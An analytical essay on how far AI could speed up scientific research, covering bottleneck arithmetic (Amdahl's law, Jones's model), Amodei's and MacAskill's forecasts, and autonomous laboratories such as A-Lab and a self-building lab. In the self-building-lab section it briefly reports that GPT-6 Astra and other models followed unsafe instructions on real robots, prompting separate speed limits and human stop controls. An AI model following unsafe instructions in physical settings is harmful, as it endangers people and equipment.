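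It is hard to find out whether the ranking is that good. Two measurements per campaign give the agents little to learn from, and if they test only the compositions they rank highest, they learn nothing about the ones they rejected. DeBardeleben wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole programme. With two slots, one such experiment would use half the capacity. DeBardeleben also cites a 2026 study by Rajwal and colleagues in which the better of two methods for ranking scientific hypotheses was still far from reliable.

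DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to the scarcity inversion. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. But a limit remains wherever a task needs something inference can't supply, such as a new measurement, or the authority and public legitimacy that only an institution can give.

This is a good answer, but it shortens the list of limits. Selection and validation stay scarce only to the extent that they depend on new measurements or someone's authority, so the basic limits are physical access and institutional choice.

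Physical access depends partly on how many instruments exist. DeBardeleben's assumption covers only work at a computer, so it leaves open whether AI could build more instruments. Somebody who expects an industrial explosion can accept the whole argument and still regard the shortage of instruments as temporary. That reasoning doesn't extend to things no factory can make, such as a unique sample or an observation that astronomers missed.

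DeBardeleben's argument about authority rests on accountability. People who misuse their authority can lose it, so their future depends on how they behave. Engineers can shape an AI's behaviour, but this does not give it the same stake in the outcome. An institution that lets an AI run an experiment therefore remains responsible for what happens. This is a good reason for institutions to keep the final decision on risky experiments, but it isn't evidence that they will. The argument is also about present AI agents, so it leaves open whether people could hold some future AI to account.

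The scarcity inversion is also compatible with very fast science, because it concerns relative scarcity. Research could go ten times as fast as today and still be short of instruments. DeBardeleben expects the shortage to vary between fields. It largely doesn't affect pure mathematics, where all the work can be done on a computer. Automated laboratories help most where samples, procedures and instruments are standardised, and less where research depends on fieldwork or very large facilities. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that how much each discipline speeds up will depend on how well it can remove the bottlenecks in checking results.

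Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, gives a separate account that puts more weight on trust. Lovén argues that AI has made judgement easy to counterfeit, producing reviews, rankings and assessments that look competent but that nobody has verified. Verified results, legitimate institutions and reliable records of where a claim came from then become scarce. So does "integration capacity", meaning how much judgement a scientific community will let AI take over before it stops trusting the journals, conferences and funders that allowed it. Lovén considers this the tightest of the four limits and thinks better tools can't remove it.

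There is some evidence that a seal of approval can mean little unless someone actually checks the work. When researchers tried to reproduce the computations in one journal issue's articles, all of which carried a badge for open data, only one in fourteen reproduced fully. But integration capacity itself is so far a hypothesis. Lovén knows of nobody who systematically collects data on it, and expects it to grow when institutions verify the work they delegate. AI could do much of the routine checking, such as confirming that the numbers agree and the code runs. Autonomous AI might therefore earn a community's trust, but the community's members would still decide how quickly to extend it.

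### More research without more progress

Lovén also warns that producing plausible but unreproducible work is getting easier faster than checking it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, go further and argue that AI could slow science as a whole even if it helps individual scientists. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare companies' and funders' use of AI to increase output to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

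Progress has no agreed measure, so Kapoor and Narayanan collect several indirect ones:

- Park and colleagues counted "disruptive" papers, meaning those whose later citers tend not to cite the work that came before. These make up a shrinking share of all papers, and their number has stayed roughly constant.
- Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then.
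- Clancy found that the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.
- Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while economic growth has been constant or falling. They found the same pattern in computer chips, crop yields and medicine.

Each measure has problems, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, is not disruptive by Park's measure. Clancy's result could mean that committees now take longer to recognise a great discovery. Kapoor and Narayanan think progress has very clearly slowed relative to the people and money going in, but they are less sure about total progress. If 500 times as many papers bring the same amount of progress, the extra papers are poor value, but they may not be doing any harm.

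Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that AI would make matters worse depends on the overproduction of papers itself being the cause. They argue that when there are too many papers to read, scientists fall back on the famous ones and miss new ideas. Chu and Evans studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas had more difficulty breaking through in fields that published more. Universities make this worse by rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish.

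The main rival explanation for the slowdown is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is a partial explanation at best, because better tools and new fields keep making other discoveries easy. If the remaining problems are simply harder, a million AI researchers are what science needs, but if the trouble is too many papers, they could make good ideas even harder to find. Bloom's results fit either explanation.

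More direct evidence comes from scientists who already use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, cites a study by Hao and colleagues. It found that scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. But research that used AI moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from new questions. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that these are correlations. Ambitious scientists might both adopt AI early and publish more anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan also found errors in the use of machine learning in over 600 papers across 30 fields.

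The best reply to the essay came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that reposted it. The commenter argued that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it answers are predicting what very different future systems will do. An AI at least as good as the top scientists should make fewer elementary errors, could read every paper in its field, and would have no career to protect. If limited human attention is the bottleneck, research that AI systems both write and read might avoid it.

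Narayanan partly answers this in a later Substack note. He sets aside the weaknesses of current research agents because developers might soon overcome them, and argues that the paradox would remain for two reasons. Everyone uses the same or similar models, so their ideas become more alike, and nobody can measure true progress while it is happening, so people optimise for output.

The first problem looks fixable because developers could train models to differ, though a million copies of one model could easily share a mistake that a million people would not. The second is harder because an AI that reads everything may still be unable to tell which new idea will matter in twenty years. If its developers reward it for what they can measure, it will also have the same bad incentives as a professor seeking promotion.

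Narayanan's evidence from software supports a narrower conclusion. He says that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code and release software moderately faster, but that the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so there will "still be a human bottleneck", and he welcomes this as a way of staying in control. However, he is predicting that AI will not run the whole process alone, which is not evidence about what would happen if it did.

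An example from drug discovery shows how much delay good organisation can remove. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules is AI drug design. Blekhman attributes the speed to the company's own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and vets on standby, and concludes that institutions have to fix the bottlenecks because no model will. People who think autonomous AI would remove the limits could reply that they expect it to carry out this kind of reorganisation. But somebody still had to approve the protocols in advance, and although 24 hours is enough to get early results from cells and mice, finding out whether patients live longer takes more time.

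## The middle view and the arithmetic of slow steps

Some forecasters accept that the limits are real but still expect AI to speed up science roughly tenfold. That is a much smaller speedup than the removal claim implies, but a much larger one than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. How plausible it is depends largely on what share of a research project AI can speed up, and simple arithmetic gives the overall speedup for any given share.

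### Amodei's five limits

The best-known version of this view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone for weeks, and millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run.

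Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each kind of work. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five things that could be in short supply or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
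- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors grow so quickly in a chaotic system that even an enormously powerful AI could predict it only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get past them.
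- **Physical laws.** For example, computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

In the terms used earlier, the first item covers fixed time, and the fourth covers both permission and uptake.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain science tightly at first. He thinks intelligence "routes around" them over time, although they may never fully disappear. AI might develop tests on cells that replace tests on animals, help build a bigger accelerator, or help set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He applies the same reasoning to AI self-improvement, which he thinks will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will end up setting the pace of science. Here he disagrees with the AI Futures Project.

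He estimates that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them in parallel.

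This is decent evidence that better thinking would produce more tools, though it relies on successes picked out with hindsight and omits ideas that looked as promising as CRISPR but failed in the laboratory. Amodei also says that everything else in medicine "mostly follows" from such discoveries, but that includes developing and testing treatments, which take up much of the fixed time. He allows about a year to test each drug that works very well.

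Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The rate is the same if the 1,000 years of progress take ten, but the longer period matters because experiments take a certain time and scientists have to repeat them a certain number of times. If each round took six months, one year would have room for two rounds and ten years for twenty, however many experiments scientists ran side by side.

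Amodei has since kept to roughly the same dates while dropping some of the conditions. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be one to two years away. In September 2026 he said that curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if AI were used at every stage of biomedical research and development (*Anthropic CEO: AI Could Cure Most Diseases Within 10 Years*, from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, 2026). Two months later he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

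EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay counted its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for each disease. For example, Amodei expected scientists to prevent Alzheimer's, but warned that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse. The deadline has hardly moved, because in 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would have put the results between 2031 and 2036. The newer, bolder wording comes from a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, so the essay is a better guide to his reasoning.

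### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches a similar figure for technology as a whole. It starts with research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI and can run a model of a given ability for a tenth of the cost. They think it fairly likely that AI research effort will match the human total within a decade or two and then keep growing.

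Ten times as many researchers would make less than ten times as much progress, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, giving 10,000-fold growth.

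In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (Elsewhere in the essay, their lower figure is ten billion.) Even ten million-fold growth is a thousand times what they need for a century of progress in a decade, so they conclude that such progress is more likely than not.

They give three reasons why experiments would not prevent this. Overall progress is an average across fields, so great advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. AI could also put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Finally, developers could train AI specifically for research, whereas human brains evolved for other purposes.

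The extra factor of ten is the weak point because it depends on more thinking making up for a shortage of experiments. That may work when a better design would save an experiment, but a project that needs a three-month measurement will still need three months after a ten billion-fold increase in thinking. The argument about averages is sound, but it makes the conclusion less interesting to anyone waiting for a cure, because a century of progress on average could include very little new medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics.

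### How slow steps limit the total

Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of a project's time by a factor of *a*, and the rest takes as long as before. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*)

For example, if a project takes 100 weeks and AI does 90 weeks of the work a hundred times as fast, those 90 weeks shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay as they are, and the project takes 10.9 weeks. The whole project is then only about nine times as fast. If AI could speed up 99 of the 100 weeks as much, the project would take just under two weeks, making it about fifty times as fast.

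| Share of time AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The last column shows the maximum speed-up, which depends only on the share of the work AI does not speed up. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, with nine months of work and three months of follow-up, the maximum is four. Cutting the nine months to a week already gave a speed-up of 3.7, so a faster AI could add little.

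The formula also gives a rough idea of what Amodei's estimate requires. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, a tenfold speed-up requires it to take over work that accounts for about 91% of research time, and a hundredfold speed-up requires it to take over all of the work. This is only a rough guide because the formula gives the duration of one project, whereas progress in biology as a whole also depends on throughput.

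### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The people running a real laboratory can respond to a slow step by spending more on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) includes this response in an economic model of how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress as AI improved. In the model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

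The third is a number called θ (theta). If *r* is the output of each task, then

rate of progress = constant × (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and AI then makes one of them infinitely productive. If θ were 1, progress would be the ordinary average of the two outputs, so it would become infinite too. If θ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, progress only doubles because the other task still has to be done.

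Jones takes θ = −1 as his main case, citing his study with Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ appeared to be negative in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. That study looked at differences between the people working on a project, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that a large regression calculation his computer does in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

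He then considers what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at everything they do. Let *L* be the share of research spending that goes on people, which is about two thirds, and let *ρ* (rho) be the share of their present tasks that people would keep. With θ at −1,

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (*ρL*)²

The square comes from reallocating the budget. Once machine tasks cost almost nothing, the laboratory can move the money it spent on them to the remaining tasks, so there are fewer slow tasks and each gets more money. If the laboratory could not move the money, the speed-up would be only the square root of Jones's figure, which is what Amdahl's law gives.

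| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest speed-up in Jones's model | Largest speed-up if money cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| That, plus a quarter of what people do now | 4 | 2 |
| That, plus 90% of what people do now | 225 | 15 |

A laboratory can hire more technicians to prepare samples, but spending more won't make a tumour grow faster. Where physical limits fix the time a step takes, the right-hand column is a better guide than the one beside it, so Jones's 225 is too optimistic for any field where much of the remaining work is waiting.

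Science speeds up more when machines take over more tasks than when they get better at a few. Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines do about half of the tasks that people do now, however intelligent the machines are. To reach tenfold, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive if people kept 40% of their present tasks, but only about ten times as productive if people kept 20%.

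This bears on Amodei's country of geniuses in a data centre. Jones concludes that if AI working on a computer can do no more than half of researchers' tasks, even millions of geniuses would not speed progress up tenfold. Amodei could reply that his AI can also run robots and direct people. But those people would still do physical tasks at human speed, so the reply works fully only once the robots are good enough.

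Jones also answers MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about averages. The economy needs results from many fields, and slow fields hold back growth much as slow tasks hold back a project. Health is similar, because a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. If he is right, a century of progress in mathematics and software would not make up for a lack of progress in medicine. He expects the gains to vary greatly between fields, from enormous in pure mathematics and software to perhaps modest in drug development and particle physics.

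His figures are for the first effect of a sudden improvement in AI. He expects the later effect on economic growth and computer chips to be smaller, because progress gets harder as a field advances. He also points out that a much smaller acceleration would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times what they are today.

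### A three-year project in 3.6 months

Jones's model needs numbers for particular fields. Hebenstreit and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to supply them for biomedicine. They reviewed the literature up to March 2025 and collected 20 measured or estimated speed-ups from 16 publications.

Most of the speedups were either below threefold or above tenfold. Among the smaller ones, industry reports put the gain in early drug discovery at 1.3 to 2 times, and a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Among the larger ones, an AI agent completed a genetic analysis in five minutes, while two specialist facilities quoted 10 to 12 hours for it. Another system completed research projects, from reading the literature to running computational experiments, in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks.

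Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed that AI could already double the speed of a whole project. For a future AI with the highest level of ability, they chose speed-ups of 100-fold for cognitive work and 25-fold for physical work.

Those last two figures are much less secure than the first. They come from individual tasks under favourable conditions, and some were never achieved. In one protein engineering project that normally takes 6 to 12 months, the automated version took six months, including shipping delays. The speed-up of 15 to 50 times was what the researchers thought continuous operation might achieve. The twofold figure, though, is probably out of date as an estimate of what AI can do in cognitive work, because the review is more than a year and a half old and AI has improved a great deal since.

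Hebenstreit and colleagues then apply these factors to an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. It consists of 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, of which three are biological processes that nobody can speed up. The project would take this many months:

| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
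|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the bottom right corner of the table, the project is ten times as fast. The three fixed months now take up 83% of the project, up from 8%. Even an infinitely fast AI could only shorten it to three months, a twelvefold speed-up. The speed-up also depends on physical ability. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast but leaves the laboratory work to people makes the project only about three times as fast.

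This tenfold result depends almost entirely on the assumption of three fixed months, so it doesn't confirm Amodei's estimate. The speed-up would be 21-fold with one fixed month, less than sixfold with six, and threefold if all 12 months in the laboratory were fixed. Fixed time is often longer than in this example for studies on whole animals or patients, and shorter for work on cells or computers.

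The calculation also speeds up everything except the laboratory work by a factor of 100, including ethics approval and publication. If approval still took 50 days and peer review still took 17 weeks, the project would take about nine months, a speed-up of only fourfold.

The eight senior researchers in the survey had each led or coordinated a project published in a leading journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. Their projects had taken an average of 72 months, twice as long as the imaginary one, with 73% of the time going on cognitive work. They judged whether the 100-fold and 25-fold speed-ups would be plausible for their own projects:

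| Task | Called the speed-up an overestimate | Called it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Carrying out experiments | 7 of 8 | at most 1 of 8 |
| Generating hypotheses | 7 of 8 | at most 1 of 8 |
| Ethics approval and permits | not all | 4 of 7 |
| Preparing the manuscript | not all | 4 of 8 |
| Publication | not all | 3 of 8 |

The researchers were most sceptical that AI would speed up the scientific work itself, and more open to it speeding up paperwork. This is nearly the opposite of the usual sceptical argument, in which AI does the thinking quickly and institutions slow it down. Designing experiments and generating hypotheses don't require waiting for biological processes, so there the researchers mostly doubted that AI would be good enough.

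Their doubts about carrying out experiments are more informative, because they know how long their own experiments took and why. When they rated 12 possible bottlenecks, all eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for people to set strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit. Eight people are far too few to settle any of this, as Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge.

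They assume that scientists keep using today's methods and only carry them out faster. Their most important omissions are replacing experiments on cells and animals with computer simulations, and using AI to choose experiments so well that a project needs fewer of them. They leave these changes out deliberately because they consider them too difficult to predict, but accept that either could shorten the three months that dominate their result. They also treat the project as a simple sequence of steps, although real teams work on several things at once and often have to go back and start again.

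### Two ways to beat the arithmetic

The fast view could still be right, but only if either autonomy raises *s* to nearly 1, so that AI speeds up almost every step, or AI finds a way to do without the steps it can't speed up.

Much of the case for autonomy is about *s*. Cotra argues that AI would have to take over management, approval and review, and Kokotajlo argues that robots would take over the physical work. The arithmetic supports them to the extent that, once AI thinks quickly, the range of steps it can take over matters much more than how clever it is. Going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, which no amount of extra intelligence could do at 90%.

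But autonomy raises *s* only where a step is slow because people do it or because equipment is scarce. Cells in a culture don't grow faster when an AI runs the experiment. To reduce that kind of delay, AI has to skip the slow step or repeat it fewer times. If the three fixed months in the imaginary project were three rounds of one month each, and AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only one round, the project would take 1.6 months and the speed-up would be about 22-fold.

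*AI 2027*, which takes the fast view, puts cures for most diseases about two years after superintelligence. If those cures would otherwise take the 50 to 100 years that Amodei has in mind, medical research would have to go 25 to 50 times as fast. Even if the AI did everything else instantly, the steps it could neither speed up nor replace could take up only 2–4% of the time research takes now, or three to six weeks of a three-year project.

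## Whether AI can build and run the laboratories

For the largest speed-ups, AI would have to take over nearly all the physical work of research and have enough laboratories to do it in. So far, AI is much better at running laboratories than at designing them or getting them built.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. A well-known example is A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together. It makes inorganic powders, and people give it a list of compounds to try for. For each compound it goes through a loop:

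1. **Design.** Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature for each.
2. **Make.** Robots weigh and mix the powders, then load them into one of four furnaces.
3. **Test.** A robot grinds the cooled sample, and an X-ray machine records a diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged.
4. **Analyse.** Software estimates how much of the sample is the target compound. If it is less than half, the software works out which reactions took place and proposes a recipe that avoids the unhelpful ones.

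*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run of this loop by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and by the corrected count made 36 of its 57 targets. Its initial recipes, based on the published literature, produced 30 of them, and learning from failed attempts added only six.

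*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly attributes much of the autonomy of such laboratories to reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling. Language models are already good at writing instructions for the robots. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), an AI agent produced a valid laboratory protocol on its first attempt 97% of the time, though only in simulated laboratories.

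A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, still depends on people. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (June 2026), a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops A-Lab, and the robots can't always recover. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. People also maintain and improve the equipment and decide what to investigate. Even so, A-Lab now gets through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

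### A-Lab's 41 new materials

The 2023 *Nature* paper originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Further work by people raised the total to 43. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

Leeman and colleagues found two main problems. The software that interpreted the diffraction patterns was unreliable and often identified a new compound where a mixture of known ones fitted the pattern better. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own positions in a crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the resulting material may already be known. They thought this was likely for two thirds of the compounds.

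In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed the other four as inconclusive.

The correction does not fully answer the criticism, because the corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. A-Lab may therefore have made most of its targets but discovered little or nothing. The robots worked well, but the analysis was weak. Analysis matters a great deal in an autonomous laboratory because each result determines the next experiment.

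The Berkeley team has since built a second version of A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, for materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to make 352 samples of possible battery electrolytes, with AI agents based on GPT-5 designing experiments. The number of samples that were both fairly pure and good conductors rose from one in the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) to four in their last 75 (5.33%). Counts this small are weak evidence that the agents were learning.

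People still seal each sample under a plastic film before the X-ray test. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated the whole process but left some steps to people for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility.

### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

In a project that OpenAI announced in February 2026, GPT-5 made more of the scientific decisions. OpenAI connected it to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston, a robotic laboratory that scientists use remotely. The aim was to find a cheaper way of making proteins without growing living cells, by mixing cells' protein-making machinery with DNA, salts and other ingredients.

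GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, left them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote its hypotheses in a notebook and designed the next round.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.) The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

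People loaded and unloaded the machines, and after early results varied too much, they also changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and people bought the ones they could find. They left out most of the suggested enzymes because no supplier sold them.

After the third round, people also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Before the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but so many things had changed at once that no one can tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The $422 figure comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes.

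The experiment still shows that a general-purpose model can plan thousands of useful experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment covered only one protein and one production system, and that it needed experienced operators.

### Better designs and fewer tests

AI can also reduce laboratory work by proposing better candidates. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, general-purpose models designed new proteins using reasoning and code. According to *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Protein-Design Preprint* (2026), from the Chinese news site iFeng, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

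OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs by GPT-6.2. Of these, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable, but GPT-6.2 does not seem to have overtaken the specialised tools at this task. It did better when it started from proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% of the new versions bound.

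In this project, GPT-6.2 reduced the number of tests a laboratory would need, but it did not run a laboratory. At an 11% success rate, finding one protein that binds takes about nine tests, and at 50% it would take two. That would save a lot of material and robot time, but it would hardly shorten a project that runs all 322 tests in parallel unless the better designs also made a later round unnecessary.

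### A laboratory that makes its own parts

The closest thing to an AI building its own laboratory is a system from the University of Toronto and the University of Amsterdam. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra scientific goals, photographs of a laboratory and access to its equipment. The AI built a simulation of the room, worked out which abilities were missing and developed them, first in the simulation and then on real robots.

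In one test, a device for lighting and stirring samples had nothing to hold the vials in place. The AI designed and 3D-printed a holder with three openings. A robot arm then lifted the holder off the printer, pressed it into an empty slot and placed a vial in the holder. The device stirred the vial for a minute. In another test, the AI ran an experiment on quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, and then a robot arm moved the plate between instruments.

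This goes beyond running a ready-made laboratory, but a plastic holder is much simpler than an X-ray machine. The researchers supplied the printer, the robots and the instruments, prepared the chemical solutions by hand and approved the plan for the quantum-dot experiment. They sometimes had to intervene when AI agents couldn't resolve disagreements. The AI's larger designs exist only in simulation. They include 10,000 combinations of equipment position and robot grip for a glovebox, and a building in which a mobile robot takes samples to another floor by lift.

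Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Their system therefore has separate safety controls that limit the robot arm's speed and stop the arm after unexpected contact, and a person can halt the whole experiment at any time.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in physics. Agents based on GPT and Claude models served as principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. People assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do and set limits on voltage and power.

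| | AI's part in running experiments | AI's part in designing equipment | AI's part in obtaining or building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Chooses recipes, directs robots and interprets results | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Designs plates and interprets results | None reported | Suggested ingredients for people to buy |
| GPT-6 protein designs | Designs the proteins for other people to test | None reported | None reported |
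| Self-Building Labs | Plans experiments and directs robots | Designed a vial holder, and laid out laboratories in simulation | Printed and fitted the holder |

There appears to be no published case of an AI system buying its own scientific instruments, hiring contractors or getting a laboratory built. This may be partly because nobody has given one the budget and authority to try. An AI that can plan a laboratory could probably order a centrifuge, but putting up a building is harder because it depends on many more people and takes much longer.

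### How long it takes to build a laboratory

Two automated laboratories at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Washington State, show how much the building matters. Both study microbes and use automation supplied by Ginkgo.

The smaller one, AMP2, has 14 robots and 18 instruments and cost $4.7 million, according to the trade publication SynBioBeta. The design was already done when Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced the order on 30 July 2025, and PNNL (2026) reports that the laboratory was running by January 2026. It took about six months because the robots went into an existing facility.

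The larger one, M2PC, is among the most ambitious automated laboratories under construction. It will have 97 robots and more than 100 instruments. The automation contract is worth $47 million, and a notice on the construction site ConstructConnect caps the price of the building at $30 million. Its timetable comes mainly from EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, the web page of the research facility that it will extend:

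| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Report of a planning workshop |
| Fiscal year 2024 | Approval by the Department of Energy's Office of Science |
| November 2025 | Contracts |
| October 2026 | Start of construction |
| May 2028 | Target date for moving into the building |
| Fiscal year 2029 | Opening to outside researchers |

The whole process will take about seven years, nearly five of which passed before construction started. AI could plausibly shorten the planning and design, but it couldn't approve or fund the project. A private company might avoid much of this delay. Recursion, a drug-discovery company, put its robots in a former sports shop in Salt Lake City, where they can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Kokotajlo's idea of converting existing factories therefore looks reasonable for a laboratory that fits into an ordinary building.

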